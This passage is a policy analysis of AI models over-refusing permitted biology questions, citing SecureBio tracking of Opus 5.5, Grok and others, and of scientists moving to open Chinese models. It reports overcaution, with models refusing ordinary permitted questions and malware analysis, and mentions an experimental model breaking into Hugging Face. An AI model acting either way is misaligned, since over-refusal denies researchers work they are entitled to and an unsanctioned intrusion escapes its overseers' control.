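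The complaint is based on a single question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. Still, the complaint is credible, because SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found the same problem on many more questions. In late October, Opus 5.5 answered little more than a third of the questions that it should always answer. A week later, after Anthropic adjusted its safeguards, it answered more than half.

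| Model | Tested in 2026 | Hazardous questions refused | Permitted questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 97–99% |
| Beam | November | 64.6% | 97.2% |

The low scores for Opus 5.5 make the problem look worse than it is for an ordinary biologist, because SecureBio deliberately included harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. But a virologist asks many such questions and would notice the problem.

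The table also weakens the claim that strict American limits force scientists to use Chinese models. Grok, which is American, answered nearly all of the permitted questions and refused about four in five of the hazardous ones. When Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro much stricter on hazardous questions earlier in the year, SecureBio found no loss on the permitted ones. If Claude refuses a biologist's question, the biologist can therefore try another American company's model first. Those who still choose an open model may do so because it is cheap or because it lets them keep their data in the laboratory.

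The clearest example of someone turning to a Chinese model after a refusal comes from cybersecurity. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the investigators used a Chinese open model instead, as Hall reports. The same could happen in an outbreak if a public-health laboratory needs urgent help with a dangerous virus and has no time to apply for vetted access.

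No known federal requirement led to Opus 5.5's refusals or Grok's more permissive answers, so it is misleading to blame "US rules" for the refusals. The US government is more likely to contribute to displacement by being unpredictable. A foreign laboratory that lost access to Fable overnight in June has a good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup, because nobody can withdraw it. No one has published a count of how many laboratories have done this.

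Displacement is a security problem as well as a nuisance. Marshall and colleagues warn that a malicious user can take each question to whichever model will answer it. They want developers to agree on a minimum standard under which every model would refuse a narrow set of the most dangerous questions, answer the next tier only for verified researchers, and answer the rest for everyone. An American company could adopt the lower tiers immediately and lose fewer honest scientists to its competitors. The top tier would work only if developers of open models adopted it too, and no US agency can make a Chinese company do that.
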